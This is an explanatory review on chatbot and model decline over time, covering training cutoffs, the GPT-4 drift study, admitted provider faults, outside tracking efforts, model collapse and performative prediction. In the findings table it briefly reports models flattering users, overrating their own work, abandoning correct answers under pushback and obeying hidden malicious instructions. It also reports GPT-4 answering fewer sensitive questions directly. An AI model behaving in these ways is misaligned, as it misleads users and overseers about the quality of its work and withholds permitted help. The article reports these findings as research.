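The yearbook photo tests used convolutional networks, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image, and multilayer perceptrons, which treat the image as a list of pixels. They also included nine *frozen pretrained encoders*, networks that others had already trained on large general image collections. Only a final layer learned from the portraits. Because guessing gives 50% accuracy, the last column shows the decay divided by the model's initial advantage over guessing.

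| Model | End of training period | Later years | Decay | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen encoder) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| DINOv3-S (frozen encoder) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

Every convolutional network was more accurate on later years than every frozen encoder, although the encoders lost fewer percentage points. The encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points, and the convolutional networks between 12.3 and 13.9. But a model that starts at 66% can lose only a little accuracy before it reaches the level of guessing. Eight of the nine encoders lost between 39% and 50% of their advantage over guessing, compared with 32% or 33% for the convolutional networks. When the training data ended in 1944, the encoders also lost more percentage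 points, with an average of 21.4 against 16.7 for the convolutional networks.

Holzinger and Colletti attribute the pattern to the features each network uses. In their view, the details that best separate men from women in one period are also the most specific to that period, so they raise accuracy at first but become less useful soonest. They also measured how strongly each pixel affected the output. In the large convolutional network trained through 1970, the influential pixels formed two spots at the eyes, while in a large multilayer perceptron they were spread over the whole picture, including the background.

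The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. Holzinger and Colletti did not isolate the features that faded, and their networks also differed in size. The smallest convolutional network lost fewer points than the two larger ones. A model with a high starting score also has more points to lose, whatever features produced that score.

Accuracy can also rise on later data. The large convolutional network trained through 1978 correctly classified 85.9% of that year's photos and 91.4% of those from later years. The later photos were easier for the network, which had not itself improved.

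On the Amazon reviews, the models predicted the number of stars from the text. Recurrent networks, which read the words in order, initially fitted the reviews better than networks that ignored word order, but their errors grew faster over time. With training data only from the first half of 2014, their average squared error on later reviews was 1.10, compared with 0.99 for the networks that ignored word order. With data up to the first half of 2017, the recurrent networks were still more accurate, with an error of 0.79 against 0.82. They did worse only when they had the least training data and were used for the longest time after training.

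When assigning scientific papers to seven broad subjects, 18 of the 20 models lost only 2.5 to 3.7 points of AUROC. However, the networks that Holzinger and Colletti trained themselves all used text encoded by RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019, so a model "trained up to 2008" could draw on what RoBERTa had learned from more recent text. The image encoders had similarly learned from modern photos, which makes their losses on the portraits more notable.

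### Chatbots and events after the training cutoff

A chatbot's *training cutoff* is the date when its training data end. *Re-Search* (2026) lists the cutoffs that providers give, such as July 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some providers don't publish one. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's cutoff by asking it about dated events and finding when its knowledge ends.

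*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) sorted questions by the year of the medical guideline they were about. Accuracy fell in a roughly straight line as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the models' training cutoff. A likely reason is that a guideline from five years ago has had time to appear in textbooks, articles and lecture notes, while one from the last month of the training data may appear only a few times.

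Models can also make wrong judgements because they lack facts. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether language models can tell real references to scientific papers from invented ones. On papers that were probably too new for most of the models' training data, the rate at which four models, including GPT-5.1, wrongly flagged real references as invented rose by 35 to 62 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 25% of the real references, so a gap in knowledge need not lead to so many errors.

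The measured drop depends on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) built multiple-choice questions from sentences in Wikipedia's archive of current events, then had another model reword them without changing the answers.

| Model | Change after the cutoff, original wording | Change after the cutoff, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −2.7 points | −0.6 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 points | +2.8 points |
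| GPT-4o-mini | −7.6 points | −5.0 points |

The training data may have included some of the older sentences word for word, which would have made the original questions about earlier events easier. Rewording removes some of that advantage, so part of the apparent decline probably wasn't a loss of knowledge. Small drops are also more common in multiple-choice tests, where a model can often rule out wrong answers without having learned about the event.

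*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which newer language models were more capable but often declined faster on tasks about the future. As with the yearbook photos, a model that starts higher and declines faster may still be the better choice.

These results don't show that old models lose skills. Lazaridou and colleagues tested knowledge and skill separately. They asked models to name the holders of various government posts in 2019, and models whose training data ended earlier were less accurate. They then gave models news articles from 2009 with questions that the articles answered. A model trained on data up to the end of 2008 and one trained on data up to the end of 2009 both had an F1 score of 0.47, so the older model was just as good at finding an answer in a text. The test covered only one year and used models that are small by today's standards, so it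 doesn't show whether a much longer gap would matter.

Some skills do depend on dates, even though they require no new facts. *SPAN* (2025) tested language models on converting dates from 1960 to 2060 between calendars and found them less accurate for future dates. The conversion rules are the same for 2050 as for 1990, but training text probably contains far fewer worked examples for 2050. Over time, users will ask more about dates that were in the future when the model was trained, so covariate shift alone may lower the model's average accuracy.

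### How much a web search repairs

Many chatbots can now search the web for facts they never learned. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts, including football transfers, company figures and drug labels, that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest stated cutoff among the models they tested. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly without search and 91.8% with a fixed set of search results for each question. All seven model set-ups tested this way scored between 85.8% and 95.4%, excluding questions that a model declined to answer.

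Many of the remaining errors came from careless reading. The models often answered from the short extracts in search results without opening a page. In those cases they gave the outdated answer 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. In August 2026, for example, Luna ran one search, opened no pages, and wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

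Putting the right page into the prompt removed most of these errors for some models. When Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had to find the page itself, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport. With the page in the prompt, it accepted none. The much smaller Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. Walters and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B's internal calculations on football transfers. When the model failed, the player's new club scored higher than the old one at first, but the old club scored higher in the final layers.

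Search helps models less with harder questions. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that often require several steps of reasoning and whose answers change quickly.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
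| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

Gemma 4 31B had scored 92% with search in Walters and colleagues' test, so scores depend heavily on the difficulty of the questions and the search set-up. Many of Hu and colleagues' questions came from a collection whose creators had revised each question until leading models failed, so the remaining errors aren't all due to outdated knowledge. Hu and colleagues analysed the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that the main obstacle was conflicting evidence. The models often had the page with the right answer but followed another, such as an older page that was still online or a newer one about a slightly different question.

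The tests themselves can go out of date. Hu and colleagues checked the answer keys by hand and found that 76% of the annotation errors arose because the correct answer had changed since the key was written. An outdated key can make a correct answer count as an error.

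## Do chatbots get worse after release?

A chatbot's facts can become outdated without any change to the chatbot. But many users believe that chatbots themselves also get worse in the weeks after release. This can happen to a hosted model because its provider can alter it, but not to a model that is frozen.

Some alterations change the model's parameters. A provider first spends months training a model on an enormous amount of text. It then *fine-tunes* the model, training it further on a smaller scale so that it answers questions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat after release. A provider can also save money by rounding the parameters to fewer digits, which slightly alters every calculation.

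Other changes don't affect the parameters. The provider can edit the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before the user's message, or have the model reason more briefly before it answers. The software that runs the model across many chips can also develop faults. Any of these changes could happen the day after release or never, so there is no reason to expect a steady decline.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

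The best-known evidence of decline comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and of the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered each version to programmers as a fixed "snapshot", so each comparison was between two frozen models with the same name.

In one task in the first version of the paper, the models had to think step by step and then say whether a number such as 17077 is prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's improved. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some news outlets asked in their headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, and others said it was.

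Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero. They tried the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 labeled nearly all of these prime too, while the June version labeled nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. None of the four models could really tell primes from composites.

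Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the paper contained no evidence of lost *capability*, meaning what a model can do given a suitable prompt. *Behaviour*, meaning what a model does in response to a particular prompt, had changed. They expected this pattern because models got their capabilities from the first, expensive stage of training, which providers did not repeat, while fine-tuning brought out or suppressed those capabilities. The division is less clear today because later training now adds much of a model's skill in mathematics and programming.

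### What the revision changed

Chen and colleagues revised the paper, adding 500 composite numbers chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. On the enlarged set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. They also reported that the June version of GPT-4 had a strong bias towards answering "composite", and cited Narayanan and Kapoor for similar findings. By the paper's figures, the June version labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper gives the total as 99.7%, an addition error). It correctly labelled 12 of the 500 primes, or 2.4%, the same as in the paper's first version.

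The 84% is weak evidence that the March version could test for primes, because the new composites were much easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. About two thirds of the composite numbers in this range end in an even digit or a 5. Labeling those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts.

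The March version's printed answers fit this explanation. The model correctly classified 16450 as even and 9175 as divisible by 5, but its output included the false claim that 4323 leaves a remainder when divided by 3 (4323 is 3 times 1441). The model may have used more than the last digit, but its score doesn't establish that.

There is better evidence that the instruction to think step by step stopped working. In March, GPT-4 averaged 638 characters per answer, and the instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]", and the instruction made almost no difference to accuracy.

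The same thing happened on a task without yes-or-no answers. A number is *happy* if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1. When asked how many happy numbers a short interval contained, the March version was right 83.6% of the time with the instruction and 27.0% without it. The June version was right 35.2% of the time even with the instruction. A different prompt might have restored the reasoning, but anyone who relied on this one got much worse answers.

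The table gives GPT-4's results on several other tasks.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Program passes its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Program passes once any extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Correct answers in a US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers through a Wikipedia search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
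| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |

The first version of the paper reported only whether the programs worked as delivered. The chatbot's June version wrapped its code in marks that display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. After Chen and colleagues removed such additions, 35 of the 50 programs passed, compared with 26 in March. The sharpest drop in the revised paper has a similar cause. The share of answers that followed an instruction to reply yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, because the chatbot's June version used the brackets but capitalized the word.

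Formatting also explained part of the improvement on the Wikipedia questions. In one example, the March version found the right answer but did not write it in the form the search program required, so the program returned an error message.

Chance does not explain all of the changes. GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion in June than in March on 27% of the poll questions, while two runs of the March version disagreed on only 2.8% and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed but its accuracy fell by only 4.2 percentage points, so some of the new answers were corrections. Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

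Two snapshots also can't show what happened between them. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some daily and some monthly. Chen and colleagues report that most of the shifts it found were below 5%, so the large drop on prime numbers was not typical.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, because prompts and software that people have tuned to one version may fail with the next. They found no evidence for the rumour that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save money. OpenAI denied the rumour, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it was true.

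### Faults that providers have admitted

Providers have since published accounts of products that did get worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults in the software that runs its Claude models.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. If a user's request went to the wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

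A second fault made models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third affected the step in which Claude draws its next word at random from the most likely ones. Anthropic's software used a fast approximate method to find those words, and in some conditions this method returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The problem appeared after Anthropic removed an earlier workaround in August that had hidden it.

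Anthropic's own tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Average accuracy would also have changed very little at first. If going to the wrong server had turned one in five of the affected answers from right to wrong, accuracy over all requests would have fallen by 0.16 percentage points in early August and by 3.2 points in the worst hour.

A second report, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, concerns its programming assistant, Claude Code. Three changes had made the assistant worse:

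- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
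- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a wider set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Programmers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API (its interface for other software) were not affected. Testing the models through the API would therefore have revealed no problem, even though Claude Code users were right to complain.

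Anthropic states in the first report that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and in the second that it never intentionally degrades its models. Outsiders can't verify either statement. But Anthropic chose to lower the reasoning effort deliberately, after its own tests had shown that this slightly reduced intelligence. It told users about the change in the program and evidently regards it as a trade-off between quality and speed, but users who never changed the setting got a worse product.

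OpenAI has had similar complaints about Codex, its programming assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's own use of the product and its main metrics had not immediately shown a problem, but that it investigated because of growing public reports of poor performance around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, acknowledged in May 2026 that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex for 48 hours, and announced the next day that the fix was complete.

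In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. Complaints are therefore worth investigating, but alone they are weak evidence, because people also complain when nothing has changed. As Narayanan and Kapoor noted, someone who uses a chatbot more finds more of its limits. The admitted faults ended when engineers undid the changes, which one would not expect if models simply wore out.

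### Tracking a model from outside

An independent tester who asks the same questions every day will get varying scores even if the model stays the same. For *LLM regression testing*, a post on a software company's blog, Arnob (2026) ran one model ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems without changing anything. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, a difference of seven problems. In 22% of the possible pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least 3 percentage points, so a tester who compared one run before a suspected change with one run after it could have seen a decline even if the model hadn't changed.

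Comparing the runs problem by problem avoids this mistake. If a model has got worse, many more problems should switch from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Arnob applied a test of this kind, and it flagged none of the pairs.

The most careful public attempt to track a recent model is LiveNerf ("nerf" is gamers' slang for weakening something), a project by a programmer who writes as NinjaHawk. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes daily tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that began about two and a half days after its launch.

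NinjaHawk first tested the model four times on each of 2,336 questions from science, general knowledge and mathematics tests. On about 97% of the questions, the model was right every time or wrong every time, which made them of little use for detecting small changes. The remaining 78 questions, which it got right only some of the time, became the panel. Accuracy on the panel was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. The standard error of each change from the first period was 1.8 points, so we would expect differences of this size from chance.

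The panel is likely to detect a decline in a ten-day period only if accuracy falls by about 6.6 points, or roughly five of the 78 questions. These are the questions a slightly weaker model should get wrong first, so the panel could detect a small overall decline. A 6.6-point fall on the panel, with no change on the other questions, would lower accuracy over the full 2,336 by only about 0.2 points.

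NinjaHawk also tested the panel by making the model worse on purpose.

| Deliberate change | Accuracy on the panel | Length of output |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high effort | −4.2 points (standard error 3.9) | −26% |
| Low instead of high effort | −8.3 points (standard error 4.5) | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 points (standard error 6.3) | −23% |

Accuracy alone could not reliably show that an older model had replaced the newer one. Output length was more informative. Its median varied by only about 3% between the ten-day periods of the daily tests, so a secret cut from high to medium effort would probably have been noticeable.

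The panel could also miss other changes. NinjaHawk keeps Claude Code's version and settings fixed, which is sensible for testing the model but excludes changes that Anthropic makes to the program around it. The questions are also short, whereas the March 2026 bug appeared only in long sessions that a user had left idle. Any decline in the first two and a half days would be part of the baseline.

LiveNerf is also one person's project, covering one model for about a month, and some of its questions are flawed. Of 80 questions that NinjaHawk reviewed, eight seemed to have wrong answer keys and about 30 were ambiguous. Selecting questions that a model sometimes gets wrong tends to bring in faulty ones. NinjaHawk kept the flawed questions in the panel to avoid changing the test midway, and concludes only that there is no good evidence of a lasting decline on the panel's questions.

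### How long the old weaknesses last

Most people who use a chatbot for several years move from one model to its successors. Zou turned to this kind of change three years after the GPT-4 study. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026.

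For each finding, the researchers fitted a trend to the results by release date. They called the finding expired if the trend's level in September 2026 was no more than a fifth of the original effect. In one experiment from 2023, for example, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake, so that finding expires once the trend falls to 11%.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
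|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, giving up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, inventing the names of software packages, obeying malicious instructions hidden in a text |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models rating their own work too highly, praise that follows the user's preference |

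Most of the expired findings were failures that newer models no longer show, which is strong evidence that successive models have improved on the weaknesses researchers knew about. This evidence doesn't cover weaknesses that only the newer models have, because nobody had published findings about those. The "expired" verdict also depends on the trend, so some new models may still have the problem, and some do still invent references. The strengthened findings are also a warning that a chatbot can become better at arithmetic while becoming more inclined to flatter.

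This doesn't mean that an old model has improved. The version of GPT-3.5 that invented references in 2023 would presumably still invent them if someone ran it today. But claims about "AI" based on such a model can go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou found that most of the effects had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication.

Research is often published too slowly to show how a chatbot is performing now. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models, and found that the models had been out for a median of 474 days, or nearly 16 months, when the results appeared online. Of the publications from 2026, 69% tested models that were at least a year old.

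By then the provider may be about to withdraw the model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counted 20,575 papers that used models that major providers host without releasing the parameters. By June 2026, 72% of these papers relied on at least one model that its provider had retired or marked for retirement. For 1,348 papers, every such model had been shut down, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service or check whether the models changed while they were in use. Researchers who use a model with published parameters can avoid this by keeping a copy, which will not change.

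## When a model keeps learning or shapes its own data

Repeated training can produce worse and worse models even if the outside world stays the same. This can happen when models learn from the output of earlier models, when people react to a model's predictions, or when engineers train one network for a very long time. This is the closest research finding to Myers's picture of errors that produce more errors. The decline depends on the number of training rounds, not the time between them.

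### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Chatbots learn from text on the internet, and chatbots now write some of that text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues studied what happens when each model's output becomes the next model's training data. They call the result *model collapse*. Rare content disappears first. Later, the output looks little like the original data and often varies much less.

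The simplest case is a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose a program measures the heights of $n$ people and fits a bell curve to them. It then draws $n$ invented heights from that curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on. The standard method of fitting, *maximum likelihood*, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

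This is slightly too small on average, because the sample mean lies closer to the sampled heights than the true mean $\mu$ does. To see how much too small, split the squared distances from the true mean into two parts:

$$\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)^2 = \sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2 + n(\bar{x}-\mu)^2.$$

The left side averages $n\sigma^2$ and the last term averages $\sigma^2$, which leaves $(n-1)\sigma^2$ for the sum in the estimate. The expected variance therefore shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/n$. The next round starts from the narrower curve and shrinks it again, so after $t$ rounds

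$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t\sigma_0^2.$$

With 100 heights, 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. Larger samples slow the loss in proportion to their size. Half the variance is gone after 69 rounds with 100 heights, and after about 690,000 rounds with a million.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the variance estimate correct on average, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1. Suppose each round raises or cuts the variance by half, with equal probability. The average stays the same, but one rise and one cut together leave 75% of the original variance. Similarly, with 100 heights and the corrected formula, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very wide curves keep the average unchanged. Without the correction, a typical run has about 13% left.

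The same theorem states that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what "model collapse" means, attributes this growth to the wandering of the mean rather than to the lost variety. The variety vanishes with either variance formula, but the expected error grows without limit only with the corrected one, which divides by $n-1$. With that formula, the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point is $t\sigma_0^2/n$. With the maximum-likelihood formula, which divides by $n$, it never exceeds $\sigma_0^2$, because the steps get smaller as the curve narrows.

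Words disappear in much the same way. If a word appears once in a text, a new text of the same length drawn from the same frequencies will lack it about 37% of the time, whether the texts have 10,000 words or a million. Once the word is missing, no later round can bring it back. A word that appears 100 times is practically certain to survive the round.

### Language models trained on their own text

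Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which is small by today's standards. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. Performance got worse over the rounds, but only slightly when they kept a random tenth of the original text in each round.

The later models produced some kinds of text that the first model would almost never have produced. But the average error did not keep growing. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, plots in a 2023 version of the paper show perplexity rising, then falling and levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. The models also generated their continuations with *beam search*, which looks for the most probable text and so favours common phrases. Some of the narrowing may therefore have come from the search rather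 than the repeated training.

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) repeated the experiment with text drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. Each round started from the original OPT-125m. The first fine-tuned model had a perplexity of 47 on human text. The table gives the results after ten rounds.

| Human text in each round | Perplexity | Rare words kept in the training text |
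|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 59% |
| 10% | 68 | 69% |
| 30% | 56 | 81% |
| 50% | 52 | 89% |

When the training data included human text, the decline levelled off. Le also trained much simpler models, which only count sequences of up to three words, on books by Darwin and Melville. Without fresh text, these models lost about four in five of their rarer words in twelve rounds. A calculation based only on word frequencies and random sampling predicted the share of words they kept, with an error of at most three percentage points. Geneticists use the same calculation for the loss of rare gene variants in small populations.

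Keeping only a model's most probable text can make the loss of rare words much worse, because this filter favours whatever is already common. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's samples to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% for a random half.

### Adding to the data instead of replacing them

In the height example, the program throws away the real measurements after the first round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the program keeps them and adds each round's synthetic data. It gives an exact answer for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs.

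The first model learns from $T$ real examples whose outcomes contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each later model learns from outcomes that its predecessor generated, with new noise added. Earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues had shown that if each batch replaces the last, the expected squared error after $k$ rounds, not counting noise in the test data, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times k.$$

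If the batches accumulate, it is

$$E_1\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right),$$

where $E_1$ is the first model's error, which the previous formula gives for $k = 1$. However large $k$ becomes, the sum in brackets stays below $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

With 10 inputs, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After 100 rounds, the error is 10 if each round's data replaces the old data and 0.16 if the data accumulates. With replacement, the error grows by 0.1 each round. By round 15 it is 15 times the original, whereas Myers's doubling would make it 16,384 times the original.

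Accumulation keeps the error bounded because the $i$-th batch is only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives. Its noise moves the model $1/i$ as far as it would alone, which adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error, and these additions have a finite sum. If each model instead trains only on data from its predecessor, the error grows without limit even if the batches keep getting larger, though only like the logarithm of $k$. In the example, it would be about 0.5 after 100 rounds.

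Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. The error rose with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. They trained the models on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. In a model that generates pictures of faces, the error rose even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

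In the regression, accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but the error can still eventually rise to as much as 64% above the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise argues that accumulating so much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

### Which case resembles real training?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement is unrealistic because nobody deletes the existing data on the internet after training a model. They point out that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and its third on 15 trillion. They don't expect a catastrophic or endless rise in average error, but they do expect some rare content to disappear, at an unknown rate. Schaeffer and one coauthor had also worked on the accumulation result, so this is not an independent assessment of that result, though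 the point about deletion is hard to dispute.

Much of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. *Context Collapse* (2026), for example, cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. A model stuck at an error of 5% would have collapsed by this definition, even though it is not getting worse.

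The kind of synthetic text also matters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Some learned from web pages rephrased by another model, and others from textbook-style chapters it wrote from keywords or outlines. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on the synthetic textbooks gave notably worse results. A likely reason is that a rephrased page keeps what its human author knew, while a chapter written from keywords depends much more on what the model had learned. The study covered one round of generating text and training on it, so it does not show what happens when the process repeats.

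*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) argues against forecasts that AI will improve itself without limit and with less and less outside help. It claims that models lose variety and drift from the truth if the share of outside information in their training data falls towards zero. This holds for a model that learns only from its own samples, as in the height example. But a shrinking share does not guarantee it. In the accumulation result, the share of real data falls to $1/k$, yet the error stays bounded.

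Zenil's own equation for the model's mean shows what else matters. If $\alpha_t$ is the share of real data in round $t$, $\mu_P$ the true mean and $\xi_t$ the new random error, then

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\mu_t + \alpha_t\mu_P + \xi_t.$$

Suppose the share of real data is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. By round 99 the share is only 1%, but each round has closed part of the original gap between the model's mean and the true mean, so only 1% of that gap remains. Each round also adds new errors, which build up if every round uses the same number of examples but die away if the number grows fast enough. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that long-term performance depends on the balance between sample size and the share of real data, and that models cannot improve without a continuing supply of real data.

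Zenil exempts systems that learn from an outside check, such as the rules of a game. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that trains on its own mathematical proofs if a proof checker has accepted them. Zenil adds that open-ended conversation has no perfect checker, and that a second model used as a judge may also deteriorate. For ordinary text, the standard precaution is to keep including real human data, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

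### Predictions that change what people do

A model can also affect its future training data through the people who use it. If a navigation app predicts a long delay on a road, drivers avoid the road and the delay gets shorter. Researchers call this *performative prediction*.

Suppose the app first forecasts 40 minutes for a road, and the actual time is on average 45 minutes minus half the forecast. The drive then takes 25 minutes. If the company retrains the app on these trips, the next forecast is 25, which attracts drivers and raises the time to 32.5. The following forecasts are 32.5, 28.75 and 30.6. They settle at 30, the only forecast that matches the average time once drivers have reacted to it.

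If drivers react more strongly, so that the time is 66 minutes minus 1.2 times the forecast, a forecast of 30 still comes true. But an initial forecast of 31 now leads to 28.8, then 31.4, 28.3 and 32.1. The gap from 30 grows by 20% with each retraining and exceeds 6 minutes after ten rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues gave a general condition for retraining to settle in *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, states it as

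$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data shift by one unit. Plotted against the parameters, the loss must be a bowl, and the *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is the least amount by which it curves upwards. In a shallow bowl, a small change in slope moves the lowest point a long way.

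The condition follows from these definitions. If one retraining changes the parameters by a distance $\Delta$, the data shift by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$. The slope of the loss then changes by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta$, so the minimum of the loss, where the next retraining ends, moves by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta/\gamma$. When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each change is smaller than the last and the parameters converge. If the app's loss is half the squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, so the condition is that the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is below 1. The first case meets it, with a sensitivity of 0.5, but the second does not, with a sensitivity of 1.2.

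Retraining can still succeed above the limit, because the condition assumes the worst possible reaction. Some of the data may also be unaffected by the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if the unaffected share is always at least $\alpha$, the factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is multiplied by $1-\alpha$. If the forecast had no effect on the drivers for a quarter of the trips in the second example, the factor would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 and the forecasts would settle. The company could instead move each forecast only halfway to the newly measured time. The gap would then shrink by 90% in every round, because the overshoot would nearly cancel the half of the old gap that remains.

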